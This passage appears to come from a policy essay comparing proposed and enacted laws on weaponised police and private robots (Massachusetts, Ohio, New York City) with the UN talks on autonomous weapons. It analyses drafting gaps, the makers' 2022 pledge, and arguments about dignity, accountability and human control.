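The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. Boston Dynamics and two industry groups had testified for a companion bill the year before. According to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves to Pull the Plug on Armed Robots* (2026), lawmakers repeatedly cited a teenager in Phoenix who pleaded guilty to planning an attack with a drone full of explosives. Such an attack is already a crime, but the bill would let police arrest someone for having the armed drone, without having to prove what the person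 planned to do with it.

The Massachusetts Senate sent the bill to its Ways and Means Committee on 21 May. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still listed that referral as the most recent action on 2 September, so the bill did not become law before the formal session ended on 31 July, despite near-unanimous support in the House. Lawmakers can still pass bills in informal sessions until the two-year term ends in early January 2027, but a single member's objection is normally enough to stop one.

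Mintz had suggested another route, adding the ban to a large economic development bill. Senators tried this in 2024 by adopting a ban proposed by Senator Michael Moore, according to his *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I*. Hoodline reports that negotiators from the two chambers removed the ban from the final deal. The Senate passed another such package in July 2026 and sent it to negotiators. Revere Journal's *Sen. Edwards Votes in Favor of Economic Development Bill* (2026) lists $25 million for robotics research and new safeguards on AI among the package's contents, but no ban on armed robots.

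### A patient lifter, a pepper-gel drone and a bomb-disposal robot

The bill's supporters want to stop people from turning useful robots into weapons. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Responsible Robotics Act Fact Sheet* (2024) says the bill aims to ensure that robots "are only used to help people, and never to hurt them". The three machines below show how well the bill's wording fits that aim.

A robot that lifts patients carries no weapon, so only the ban on restraint could affect it. The bill doesn't define "physically restrain", and it has no exception for consent or care. Straps that hold a patient who has asked for help getting out of bed would probably not count as restraint in court. But a nursing home that let a robot grip a confused man's arm to keep him from walking into traffic would be restraining him in any ordinary sense. Even blocking his door for two minutes, with a nurse's approval,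 might count. Massachusetts courts recognise a defence of necessity, so the nurse could argue that she had no other way to protect him, but the home's lawyers might still tell it to switch the function off.

The bill's definition of a robot may exclude a lifting machine that a nurse operates from beside the bed, because it may not be working "at a distance". The bill would cover the same machine working alone in the room. This odd difference encourages care homes to keep a person nearby, which is good, though nothing in the text suggests that anyone planned it.

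A better rule would define restraint as holding or confining someone against their will, and would allow brief restraint to prevent serious injury when a responsible person has approved it. Massachusetts could still prosecute a care home that used robots to keep residents in their rooms because it was short of staff.

The school drones that Mithril Defense sells would clearly be illegal under the bill, because they carry pepper gel, which is an irritant. Possession is itself an offence, so a school would break the law just by keeping a loaded drone in a box near the ceiling. A pilot's right to defend children might excuse spraying a gunman, but it would hardly excuse months of possession beforehand. Singapore's prison robot, which carries pepper spray, would also be illegal under the bill, so a Massachusetts company could not build one, even for export.

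If Mithril removed the gel and relied on ramming, it would be less clear whether the bill bans the drone. A drone that hits someone at 60 miles an hour can do more damage than pepper gel, but the bill bans robots "equipped or mounted with a weapon", and this drone would carry only a lance for breaking windows. A prosecutor could argue that the whole drone is a weapon because its maker designed it to ram people. The defence would reply that a drone can't be equipped with itself. It is also unclear whether the bill bans a humanoid holding a kitchen knife, because the knife's maker designed it to cut food.

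The bill is therefore both too broad and too narrow. It treats a small canister of irritant as severely as a rifle, but may not cover a robot that injures people with its own weight. It does allow drones that disarm people without hurting them, such as the one that used a magnet to pull a knife from a man's hand in California, because a magnet isn't designed to injure anyone.

Bomb-disposal robots fare best under the bill. Many carry a disrupter, which breaks up a bomb with a jet of water or a solid slug. The disrupter probably doesn't count as a weapon because it is aimed at bombs rather than people, and the police exception covers it anyway.

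The exception has two drafting mistakes. It allows training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training clause, and bomb disposal is in clause (i). Read literally, the exception lets police use an armed robot on a live bomb but not practise for it. It also lets police possess and operate armed robots without letting anyone make them for police or sell them to police. Courts would probably interpret the exception in a way that avoids both problems, but the Senate could easily correct the text.

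The bill would clearly ban what the Dallas police did in 2016, because they sent explosives to kill a man, not to dispose of a bomb or destroy property. But the exception for destroying property during an imminent threat could cover police who use a robot to blow open a wall in a siege, knowing that the gunman is leaning against the other side and will probably be killed. The exception should exclude any explosive charge that is likely to injure someone.

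### Ohio, New York and a proposed moratorium

Ohio has a much narrower law, House Bill 251, which bars police from using drones armed with lethal weapons. Governor Mike DeWine signed it in summer 2026, and it takes effect 90 days later. Most of the law concerns searches. McGowan reports in *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* that police need a warrant to look inside a home by drone whenever they would need one to search it in person, with exceptions for emergencies and other cases.

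That wording appears to leave police free to fly a drone with pepper spray or a Taser. It does not cover ground robots, so it would not have stopped the Dallas police, and it does not cover private operators such as Mithril. It may not add much for drones either, because the federal ban on arming them with dangerous weapons already applies outdoors. Ohio's ban matters mainly indoors and where the Federal Aviation Administration might grant an exception to the federal ban.

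Allowing less-lethal weapons can be a reasonable choice if police use them in place of guns, despite the risk of overuse. But "lethal" is a poor dividing line, because a Taser can kill someone by making them fall on their head, and a drone might kill by ramming someone, even if it carries no weapon. Ohio makes flight data public unless an exemption applies. If police there start using force by drone, the data could help outsiders count how often they do it.

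A bill proposed by New York City Council member Jennifer Gutierrez would stop the city's police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way likely to injure someone, but it would not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. The police department, whose own policy already bans weapons on robots, replied that it uses robots to preserve life. A city law would still matter because the department couldn't loosen it by itself.

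The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium that avoids several of these gaps. Police could not equip a robot with a weapon for use against a person, physically threaten anyone with a robot, or use a robot or anything attached to it in a manner "reasonably likely to cause death or injury to a person". The last ban depends on how police use the robot rather than what its maker designed it for, so it would cover ramming, a kitchen knife and the charge on the wall.

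| Rule | Whom it binds | Machines covered | Pepper gel against a person | Deliberate ramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 (not law by 2 September 2026) | Nearly everyone | Drones and ground robots | Banned | Unclear |
| Ohio House Bill 251 (signed) | Police | Drones | Apparently allowed | Unclear |
| New York City bill (proposed) | City police | Ground robots | Banned | Banned |
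| Policing Project moratorium (proposed) | Police | Drones and ground robots | Banned | Banned |

A separate rule in the same proposal covers contact that isn't meant as force. A police robot should not deliberately touch people without their consent or block their way, except to keep them safe during a search and rescue or to keep them away from a hazard. The Massachusetts ban on restraint lacks an exception like this, which would allow a robot to stop someone from walking into a road. The rule might not allow the California drone to take the man's knife, because the magnet could touch his hand without his consent. Police would have to argue that the knife was a hazard to him or to the deputies.

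The Policing Project gives two reasons for a moratorium: American policing has weak oversight and shields officers from liability, which makes force by robot too risky for now, and there is too little research on how such robots affect people. It suggests the moratorium could last until a task force has reviewed the robots on the market, consulted affected communities, and worked out standards and changes to liability law.

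The two reasons would justify moratoriums of very different lengths. A task force could finish its research in two years, but weak oversight and legal immunity have persisted despite many attempts at reform. A moratorium that lasts until those problems are solved would be close to a permanent ban, and its supporters should say so. A task force would also struggle to measure the effects of robots that no American police department uses. Singapore's three prison robots may provide some evidence if the prison service publishes how often they spray inmates and what injuries result.

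The Policing Project also argues that the lack of rules harms both opponents and supporters. Opponents have no protection because little stops a department from arming a robot today. Supporters risk a public backlash after one bad incident, which could also end the use of unarmed robots for search and rescue. San Francisco's experience only partly supports the second point. Within a week, public outcry there ended the permission to use robots to kill, but police kept their robots.

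At the end of November 2026, after UN talks on autonomous weapons had drawn attention to the subject, EFF published a guide for lawmakers, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026). It starts from the claim that no laws protect Americans from police who use armed drones and robots. This is overstated for lethal weapons on drones, given the federal and Ohio rules, but close to true for pepper spray and for ground robots in most of the country.

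In June, Guariglia (2026) set out EFF's basic position in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*. EFF wants cities not to buy weaponised drones or robots, and calls for limits that keep multi-purpose ones from causing harm. The second demand matters more as robots get stronger, because a city that refuses to buy armed robots could still own a humanoid able to break someone's arm.

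European Union product law barely covers weaponised robots. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 excludes weapons and machines specially designed for the police or the military, so it applies to a factory robot's arm but not to a police robot's pepper spray. The EU's AI Act lists several police uses of AI as high-risk, but these involve judgements about people and evidence, such as whether a suspect is likely to reoffend, rather than physical force. The Act also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, so a patrol robot that used it to search a crowd for wanted people would need to fit one of the exceptions, whether or not it then used force.

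### The makers' pledge of 2022

In an open letter in October 2022, six robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help anyone else do so. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised to check, where possible, what customers planned to do with the robots, and to look for technical features that make misuse harder.

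The pledge covers robots that can move around and do many jobs, but not machines that a company builds as weapons from the start. The signatories added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws, presumably meaning things like military drones and bomb-disposal robots. A police department that wanted a Taser on its robot dog could try to rely on this statement, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to help others arm a robot. The pledge is most naturally read to mean that the companies would refuse, since a general-purpose robot with a new weapon is exactly what they promised to prevent.

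No outside body checks whether the companies keep their word, and the letter sets no penalty for breaking it. The companies do have some power over customers. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale forbid using its robots as weapons, so it can refuse repairs and software updates to a buyer who breaks them, but only after the violation. In 2021 the art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot it had bought and let people fire it over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the project, which went ahead anyway. Mintz notes that people elsewhere in the country sell robots with flamethrowers and mount machine guns on robot dogs.

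There are three ways to strengthen the pledge. A company could build robots that shut down when they detect an unapproved attachment, though a skilled buyer might get round this, and a false detection could stop a rescue. The US Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken pledge as a deceptive business practice, as it has with broken privacy promises, but this would reach only the company that made the pledge. A law like the Massachusetts bill would also cover a buyer who added a gun.

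That may be why companies support the bill. It would hold their competitors and customers to a rule that the signatories have already accepted. It would also protect their sales, since people who have seen a robot dog with a rifle may not want robot dogs delivering parcels. The companies would give up little. In a 2023 release from the ACLU of Massachusetts, the industry association AUVSI praised an earlier version of the bill for "preserving the proper carveouts" for the military and police. This doesn't make the bill a bad one, but the industry's support for it doesn't show whether companies would accept a ban that lost them large customers.

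Skydio did not sign the pledge, and in June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, explained why it rejected the limits on military use that people thought it had. He argued that it is easy to sit in a Silicon Valley office, decide that some use of a technology seems evil and ban it, and called this approach "ultimately misguided". Guariglia concludes that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do with its drones. This goes further than Bry's argument, which was about military use, but a police department that asked to arm a Skydio drone could reasonably quote him.

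Bry has a point that governments should decide how weapons are used, because voters can remove a government that uses them badly but have no say over a drone company's policy. By the same argument, though, elected lawmakers rather than company executives should decide whether police may arm drones, and in most places they haven't. His change of mind also shows that a company's policy gives little protection, since he could reverse it in an interview.

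### Objections to a ban

Most opponents of bans want to keep the option of using weaponised robots in emergencies. California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2681, with no votes against it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024. According to Mintz, Newsom found the bill too restrictive because it would have limited useful police work with robots and the ability to use force by robot in some circumstances.

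Police who defend armed robots usually describe an attacker who will kill more people unless a robot stops him. They often add that they have no plans to use armed robots. The Policing Project finds a second argument among people who would rule out lethal weapons but allow milder ones. They argue that a robot with pepper spray could approach a man with a knife while officers stay back, and nobody would have to shoot him.

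The second argument is better, because such incidents are far more common than mass shootings and the robot would replace a gun. It is also easier to test, although no department has published the necessary figures. Police could record how often officers shoot people with knives before and after they get the robot, and how often they spray people they would previously have talked to. If the shootings fell and the total use of force didn't rise, the case for a ban on less-lethal robots would be weak.

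An exception for emergencies undoes a ban on possession, because a police department can't use an armed robot in an emergency unless it has already bought the robot and trained people to operate it. The public then depends on rules about use, which are harder to check than the number of weapons in a storeroom because lawyers can argue for years about whether a particular threat was imminent.

Explosives are different because police already have them. Under the Massachusetts bill, a bomb squad would still have a robot and explosive charges, so a chief in the position of the Dallas police could still use them to kill someone. This would be illegal, but he might do it if he believed that many lives depended on it. A court could then consider whether he had any other choice. For an act this rare, that may be better than a standing permission, because he would have to justify the killing afterwards.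 But a chief who fears prosecution may hesitate when a robot is the only way to save a hostage.

Makers of less-lethal robots have a stronger complaint, because Mithril could not sell its current drones in Massachusetts until the legislature changed the law, even if trials elsewhere showed that the drones saved lives. The bill sets no date for lawmakers to review the evidence again. If the ban on less-lethal robots expired after, say, five years, lawmakers would have to do so, while the ban on guns and explosives could be permanent.

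The bill would also make it harder to gather that evidence in Massachusetts. The attorney general's research waiver covers only technology that detects or prevents the arming of robots. A university studying how often a pepper-spray robot hits the wrong person in a crowded corridor might not qualify, unless the attorney general accepted the project as education. The university could test with water instead, which may not count as a weapon, but few universities would want to risk a researcher being jailed if a court disagreed. The legislature could add a waiver for safety tests that use a harmless liquid.

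## Comparison with the debate over autonomous weapons

The Massachusetts bill would ban an armed robot even if a person steered it and fired every shot. Since 2014, diplomats at the United Nations have debated a narrower class, autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The Dallas robot and the drones at Deltona High School don't belong to this class because people control them remotely. A later version of Singapore's prison robot would belong to it if it sprayed inmates on its own. Few civilian robots are autonomous weapons today, but the arguments and the standards of human control in the UN debate may still apply to them.

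### Where the UN talks stand

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years and agreed on a "set of elements" for a new instrument on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

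An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons combined with other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", the definition includes systems used only to injure people or damage objects. In a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, the group's chair explains that the final definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. He also distinguishes between choosing a target and choosing a type of target. A system that soldiers send to attack a particular enemy formation appears to fall outside the definition, but one told to attack any tank it finds falls inside it. By the same logic, a guard who points to one man on a screen has chosen a target, while a guard who tells a robot to spray any intruder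 has left that choice to the robot.

The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all others. A human has to assess the legal obligations, and the users have to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and someone must be able to deactivate it in time.

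Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. In its full form, this standard requires a human to understand, decide on and be able to stop each use of force. The draft requires less, because an officer could set the limits at noon and the weapon could strike at three without further approval. Turkey stated for the record that it doesn't read the final text as requiring "constant direct human control". Limits set in advance may be enough for a ship's defences against missiles, because almost anything that fits the target profile will be a missile. They work much less well when the targets are people, because nobody can know at noon whether a man in a corridor at three will be dangerous.

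Governments met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending in a draft protocol. The meeting produced a weaker mandate, which gives the expert group two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

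*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both are right, because governments have agreed to write something after more than a decade of discussion, but the countries that oppose binding rules have given up very little.

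Counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. An instrument could be a set of voluntary guidelines, so some of the 163 may not want a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules at the Geneva meeting (The News International, 2026, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*). Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) customarily decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The CCW's last new protocol dates from 2003.

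### The Red Cross position

In *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC calls for bans on systems whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on systems that apply force directly to people instead of objects. Other autonomous weapons would be subject to strict rules, including limits on targets, area and duration, and a requirement for human supervision.

The experts' text partly covers the first ban but doesn't include the second. In August 2026, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed to fill the gap by prohibiting any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which are also triggered by their victims. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't risk hitting civilians,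 or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

It also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. These remain military objects, whereas a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The experts removed this restriction from an earlier draft.

The working paper also warns that if armies develop autonomous weapons for use against people, police may start using them too. Tear gas spread in the same way, from the trenches of the First World War to police departments in the 1920s. The ICRC thinks police use of autonomous weapons against people would probably violate human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort.

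### Why a robot fit for war could fail at policing

The law of war and the law of policing differ on most of the questions that a robot using force would have to answer.

| Question | Law of war | Law of policing |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may force target, and why? | Enemy fighters, because of their role, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting | A person who threatens someone or resists a lawful arrest, because of what that person is doing |
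| Must killing be a last resort? | Generally not, against fighters | Yes |
| How much harm to bystanders does the law tolerate? | Harm that is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage | As little as possible, since police have a duty to protect bystanders too |
| Must someone try to capture the target first? | Generally not, but soldiers must accept a surrender | Yes, where possible, since arrest is normally the aim |
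| What triggers a review? | A possible violation | Any death or injury |

Suppose four members of an armed group are staying in a farmhouse with a cook who has nothing to do with the fighting. Three of the fighters are asleep, and the fourth stands at the door with a rifle. In a war, an army could generally bomb the house without warning them. The cook's likely death would make the attack illegal only if it was excessive compared with the advantage of killing the four fighters.

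In peacetime, police could not kill the sleeping men. They could shoot the man at the door if he was about to shoot someone and no gentler means would stop him, after a warning if there was time. Otherwise they would have to surround the house, get the cook out if they could, and wait for the others to wake up and surrender.

A military robot at the farmhouse might check whether the men are fighters, whether killing them offers a military advantage, and whether the harm to the cook would be excessive. It could answer all three questions correctly, attack, and comply with the law of war. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which applies military rules, could also approve the attack. But none of those checks covers whether a sleeping man threatens anyone or whether police could arrest him. Better cameras would not help, because the robot has recognised everything correctly and is applying the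 wrong rules. Replacing its rifle with pepper spray would not help either, because it would still attack three men asleep in their beds.

Peacetime law sometimes accepts the deaths of innocent people. In 2002, Russian forces pumped a gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen with explosives held more than 900 hostages, and about 130 hostages died. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, but found that Russia had violated the right to life because it planned the rescue badly and got medical help to the hostages too slowly. A robot that used force in a crowd would likewise need a plan for the people it might hurt by mistake, including someone to treat them.

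### Heyns and Human Rights Watch on policing

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. In his 2013 report to the UN, he asked governments to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. He argued in a 2016 article in Human Rights Quarterly that the case against fully autonomous weapons is even stronger in domestic policing than in war. Police have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect, and decisions about force in peacetime require more personal judgement than decisions in combat. He concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement.

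Heyns was more open to robots that leave the decision to a person. He argued that automation can help officers see more and choose better, but that they should then meet a higher standard of responsibility because they have more control. That standard fits a remote operator, who can often wait when an officer in the room can't.

The duty to protect the public can also support the use of autonomous robots. If a gunman is shooting people and only an autonomous robot can reach him in time, a police force that keeps it switched off is failing the victims. Heyns's point about judgement is more convincing, but like Asaro's doubts about robots, it is weakest when an attack is already under way.

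*A Hazard to Human Rights*, a 2025 report published by Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, considers autonomous weapons in both war and law enforcement. It argues that they would conflict with the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and with the principles of human dignity and non-discrimination. They would threaten the right to life, it argues, because a machine could not interpret subtle human behaviour, weigh proportionality, or calm someone down so that force remained a last resort. A human negotiator can, however, try to calm someone by speaking through a robot's loudspeaker.

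The argument about peaceful assembly adds the most to the objections that apply to war. People may stay away from a lawful protest if robots that can use force are patrolling it, whether the robots carry guns or pepper spray. The same is probably true of remote-controlled robots, since protesters can't easily tell whether a person is controlling them. The report's argument is legal and can't establish how many people would stay at home.

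### Why pepper spray is legal for police and illegal in war

A robot that is legal for police can be illegal for soldiers, even though the law of war permits more killing. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits riot-control agents, such as pepper spray, as a "method of warfare" but permits them for law enforcement. It defines these agents as chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Singapore's prison robot can therefore lawfully spray an inmate who is beating another man, but an army could not lawfully use the same robot to drive enemy soldiers out of a bunker.

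One reason for the difference is that soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them can't tell whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and may retaliate with something worse than tear gas. Another is that armies have used irritants to make killing easier. In Vietnam, American forces used tear gas to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers, where they could then shoot or bomb them. These problems rarely arise in prisons, though guards could cause the second by spraying inmates and then beating them.

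Expanding bullets are another example. An 1899 declaration bans them in war because they cause terrible wounds, but many police forces use them because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit someone behind him.

Applying military limits to civilian robots would therefore allow them to attack people who threaten nobody and forbid a less harmful weapon that might have made a gun unnecessary.

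### Human dignity

Three arguments dominate the case against autonomous weapons, and they apply unevenly to civilian robots. The dignity argument concerns the way people are killed rather than the number of deaths. In 2023, the UN and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Heyns, among others, argued that a machine reduces the person it kills to a set of data. It doesn't understand death, and nobody can appeal to its mercy. On this view, the killing is wrong even if a conscientious soldier would have chosen the same target.

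Defenders reply that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either. This argument is stronger for war than for policing, because police don't shell houses and the law expects them to consider the particular person they face. The defenders' other reply, that robots might kill fewer people by mistake, is harder to answer. Suppose that in 1,000 sieges officers would kill three people by mistake and robots only one. Someone who rejects the robots on grounds of dignity has to accept two more deaths so that a human makes each decision, and this might not respect the dignity of the two people killed.

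The dignity argument against autonomous weapons is weaker for less-lethal force, because someone a robot sprays by mistake survives and can demand an apology from a human being. But he still can't explain to the robot before it fires that he has asthma. Restraint may be more degrading than spray because it lasts longer. A confused man whom a machine holds by the arms for twenty minutes is being treated as an object, even if it never hurts him. A robot that only stands between an attacker and his victim is no more degrading than a locked door.

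Remote control addresses the main form of the argument, because a person sees the suspect and can show mercy. The operator also has to hear the suspect, so a robot that uses force should have a microphone as well as a camera. People on a screen may still seem less real to the operator.

### The accountability gap

Suppose an autonomous patrol robot sprays a nurse after mistaking her for an intruder. The guard on duty didn't choose her as a target. The programmer wrote reasonable rules, and the manufacturer can show that the detector passed its tests. Each of them contributed to her injury, but a court may find that none of them committed a crime. If an autonomous weapon killed a family in war, the same gap in criminal responsibility could leave nobody to punish.

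The UN draft states that people can't transfer responsibility to machines, and it requires a responsible human chain of command. This principle is sound, but it doesn't identify who is to blame for a particular mistake. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

This is too strong for less-lethal force. The nurse mainly needs treatment, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen again. A legislature could make the robot's owner strictly liable, so that the owner pays for every wrongful injury, careless or not. Many places already treat the owners of dangerous animals this way. For a robot that only shields people, ordinary product liability is probably enough. After a killing, compensation is a poor substitute for finding out whether someone committed a crime. Strict liability would also do little against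 police departments unless lawmakers removed their immunity.

Remote control narrows the gap in responsibility because a person pulled the trigger and the records can show who it was. Requiring a guard to authorise force can create the opposite problem, where the guard is blamed for a mistake that began with the detector. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A guard who had two seconds and a blurred picture shouldn't bear full responsibility, so the robot's log should include what the guard saw and how long he had to decide.

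### Unpredictable force

The ICRC (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. It is just as uncertain whom a robot with pepper spray will strike, because a milder weapon doesn't make the robot better at recognising an attacker. Engineers can do much more to reduce the severity of the harm than to remove this uncertainty, for example by limiting how much spray the robot carries.

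The setting also affects how well anyone can predict the robot's behaviour. A warehouse owner can map the building, test the robot there and make sure few people are inside at night, whereas an army faces an enemy who is trying to deceive its weapons. A school corridor during a shooting is closer to a battlefield in this respect, because it is crowded and people don't behave as they normally would.

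With remote control, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the video link and the robot's movements. A robot that shields people can still cause harm by blocking a fire exit, but its owner can foresee this and write a rule to prevent it.

Restraint needs more caution than its gentle reputation suggests. A man whom a robot holds face down may be unable to breathe, and a force sensor can register his struggle for air as resistance. If the robot is programmed to grip harder when it meets resistance, it could kill him without exceeding any limit on contact force. A restraining robot should therefore loosen its grip when someone struggles and can't be heard breathing or speaking, even if some people escape. Rules on human control should group it with robots that use less-lethal weapons, not with those that only block the way.

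### The claim that machines would harm fewer people

Russia told the UN meeting in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war, and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. The United States argued more fully in a 2018 working paper that more precise weapons could spare civilians. This is plausible for some systems, such as those that shoot down missiles, but outsiders have no field data to check it for weapons that target people.

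The claim also depends on what would happen without the machine, so the same machine could reduce harm in war but increase it in policing. In war, the alternative may be artillery that would injure ten bystanders, and an autonomous weapon that injures two is then an improvement. In a siege at a flat, the alternative may be a negotiator who would have ended it with no injuries, so a robot that injures two people makes things worse.

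Even a proven reduction in harm would not answer all three arguments equally well. It would largely answer the worry about unpredictability, because people fear unpredictable weapons mostly for the harm they might do. It would not help the nurse find out who was responsible for her injury. Someone who holds the dignity argument as an absolute principle would still object, although the principle gets harder to defend as the number of lives saved rises.

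### Whether a treaty would cover police and private robots

A protocol to the CCW would not directly govern ordinary policing. Governments extended the convention to civil wars in 2001, but the amendment excludes internal disturbances such as riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". This exclusion covers prison fights and school shootings. A bracketed phrase in the December draft would set the same boundary by limiting the definition to the scope of the convention.

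The definition also requires a weapon. It could fit a future prison robot that sprays inmates without an officer's approval, but an unarmed humanoid that pins people down would probably fall outside it. And treaties mainly bind governments. The draft requires states to suppress violations by people on their territory. This could cover a private company working in a war, but a guard firm at a shopping centre would still be subject only to domestic law.

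A treaty outside the CCW could also cover police use. The conventions on landmines and chemical weapons apply in all circumstances, which is why the Chemical Weapons Convention needed an exception for police. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice. If governments banned the development of such weapons, police would have fewer to buy. Critics could fairly object that this would also stop work on milder systems, so negotiators would have to decide explicitly whether a robot with pepper spray should be treated the same as one with a rifle.

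In its September 2026 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, Human Rights Watch asks for references to human rights law in the text but accepts that they can wait until negotiations. Waiting is sensible if the aim is to get negotiations started. But if the references never appear, governments could later argue that the drafters left policing out on purpose.

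Human rights treaties already require police to use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, whatever machine they use. But police have no specific rule on how much of the decision to use force a machine may make.

### Design requirements that carry over

The UN texts are more useful to civilian engineers as a list of safeguards than as law. Some of the safeguards came from civilian technology. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already require human supervision, a way to switch the machine off, predictable behaviour and limits on where it operates.

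| Requirement in the December 2025 draft | On a patrol robot with pepper spray |
|---|---|
| Limits on target type, duration, area and number of attacks | It can use the spray only on one floor, for ten minutes after a confirmed alarm, in three bursts at most |
| No significant change to the mission without human intervention | It can't learn new reasons for spraying people while on patrol |
| Timely deactivation | A guard or an officer at the scene can close the valve at once |
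| Testing in realistic conditions | The owner stages false alarms in the actual building, with the lights off and staff running |
| Measures against automation bias | The guard sees the plain video before the robot's label |
| Legal review before use | A lawyer from outside the company checks the robot's rules for force before anyone buys it |

Some requirements for autonomous weapons don't transfer to civilian robots. The draft mentions self-destruct mechanisms, which can keep a lost weapon from killing someone later but would make no sense in a hospital. A private firm has no military chain of command, so it would need to name one person responsible for each robot on each shift.

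The ICRC's distinction between people and objects is partly useful. A drone that jams a gun, like the one Brecourt Solutions is developing, targets an object and could end an attack without injuring the attacker. But someone is holding any gun that is in use, so a drone that searches for guns is in practice searching for people, including police officers. Targeting the gun makes the force milder but still requires identifying the right person.

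The draft's limits on time, area and number of attacks also can't replace a human decision about the person in front of the robot. They reduce how many people a robot could wrongly spray, but it could still spray someone who is lying on the floor with his hands visible. For civilian robots that use weapons or hold people, the full standard of meaningful human control is therefore a better starting point than the UN text. A person should approve each burst of spray or each hold and be able to stop it. The robot's owner should also report every injury, including those that nobody considers a violation.
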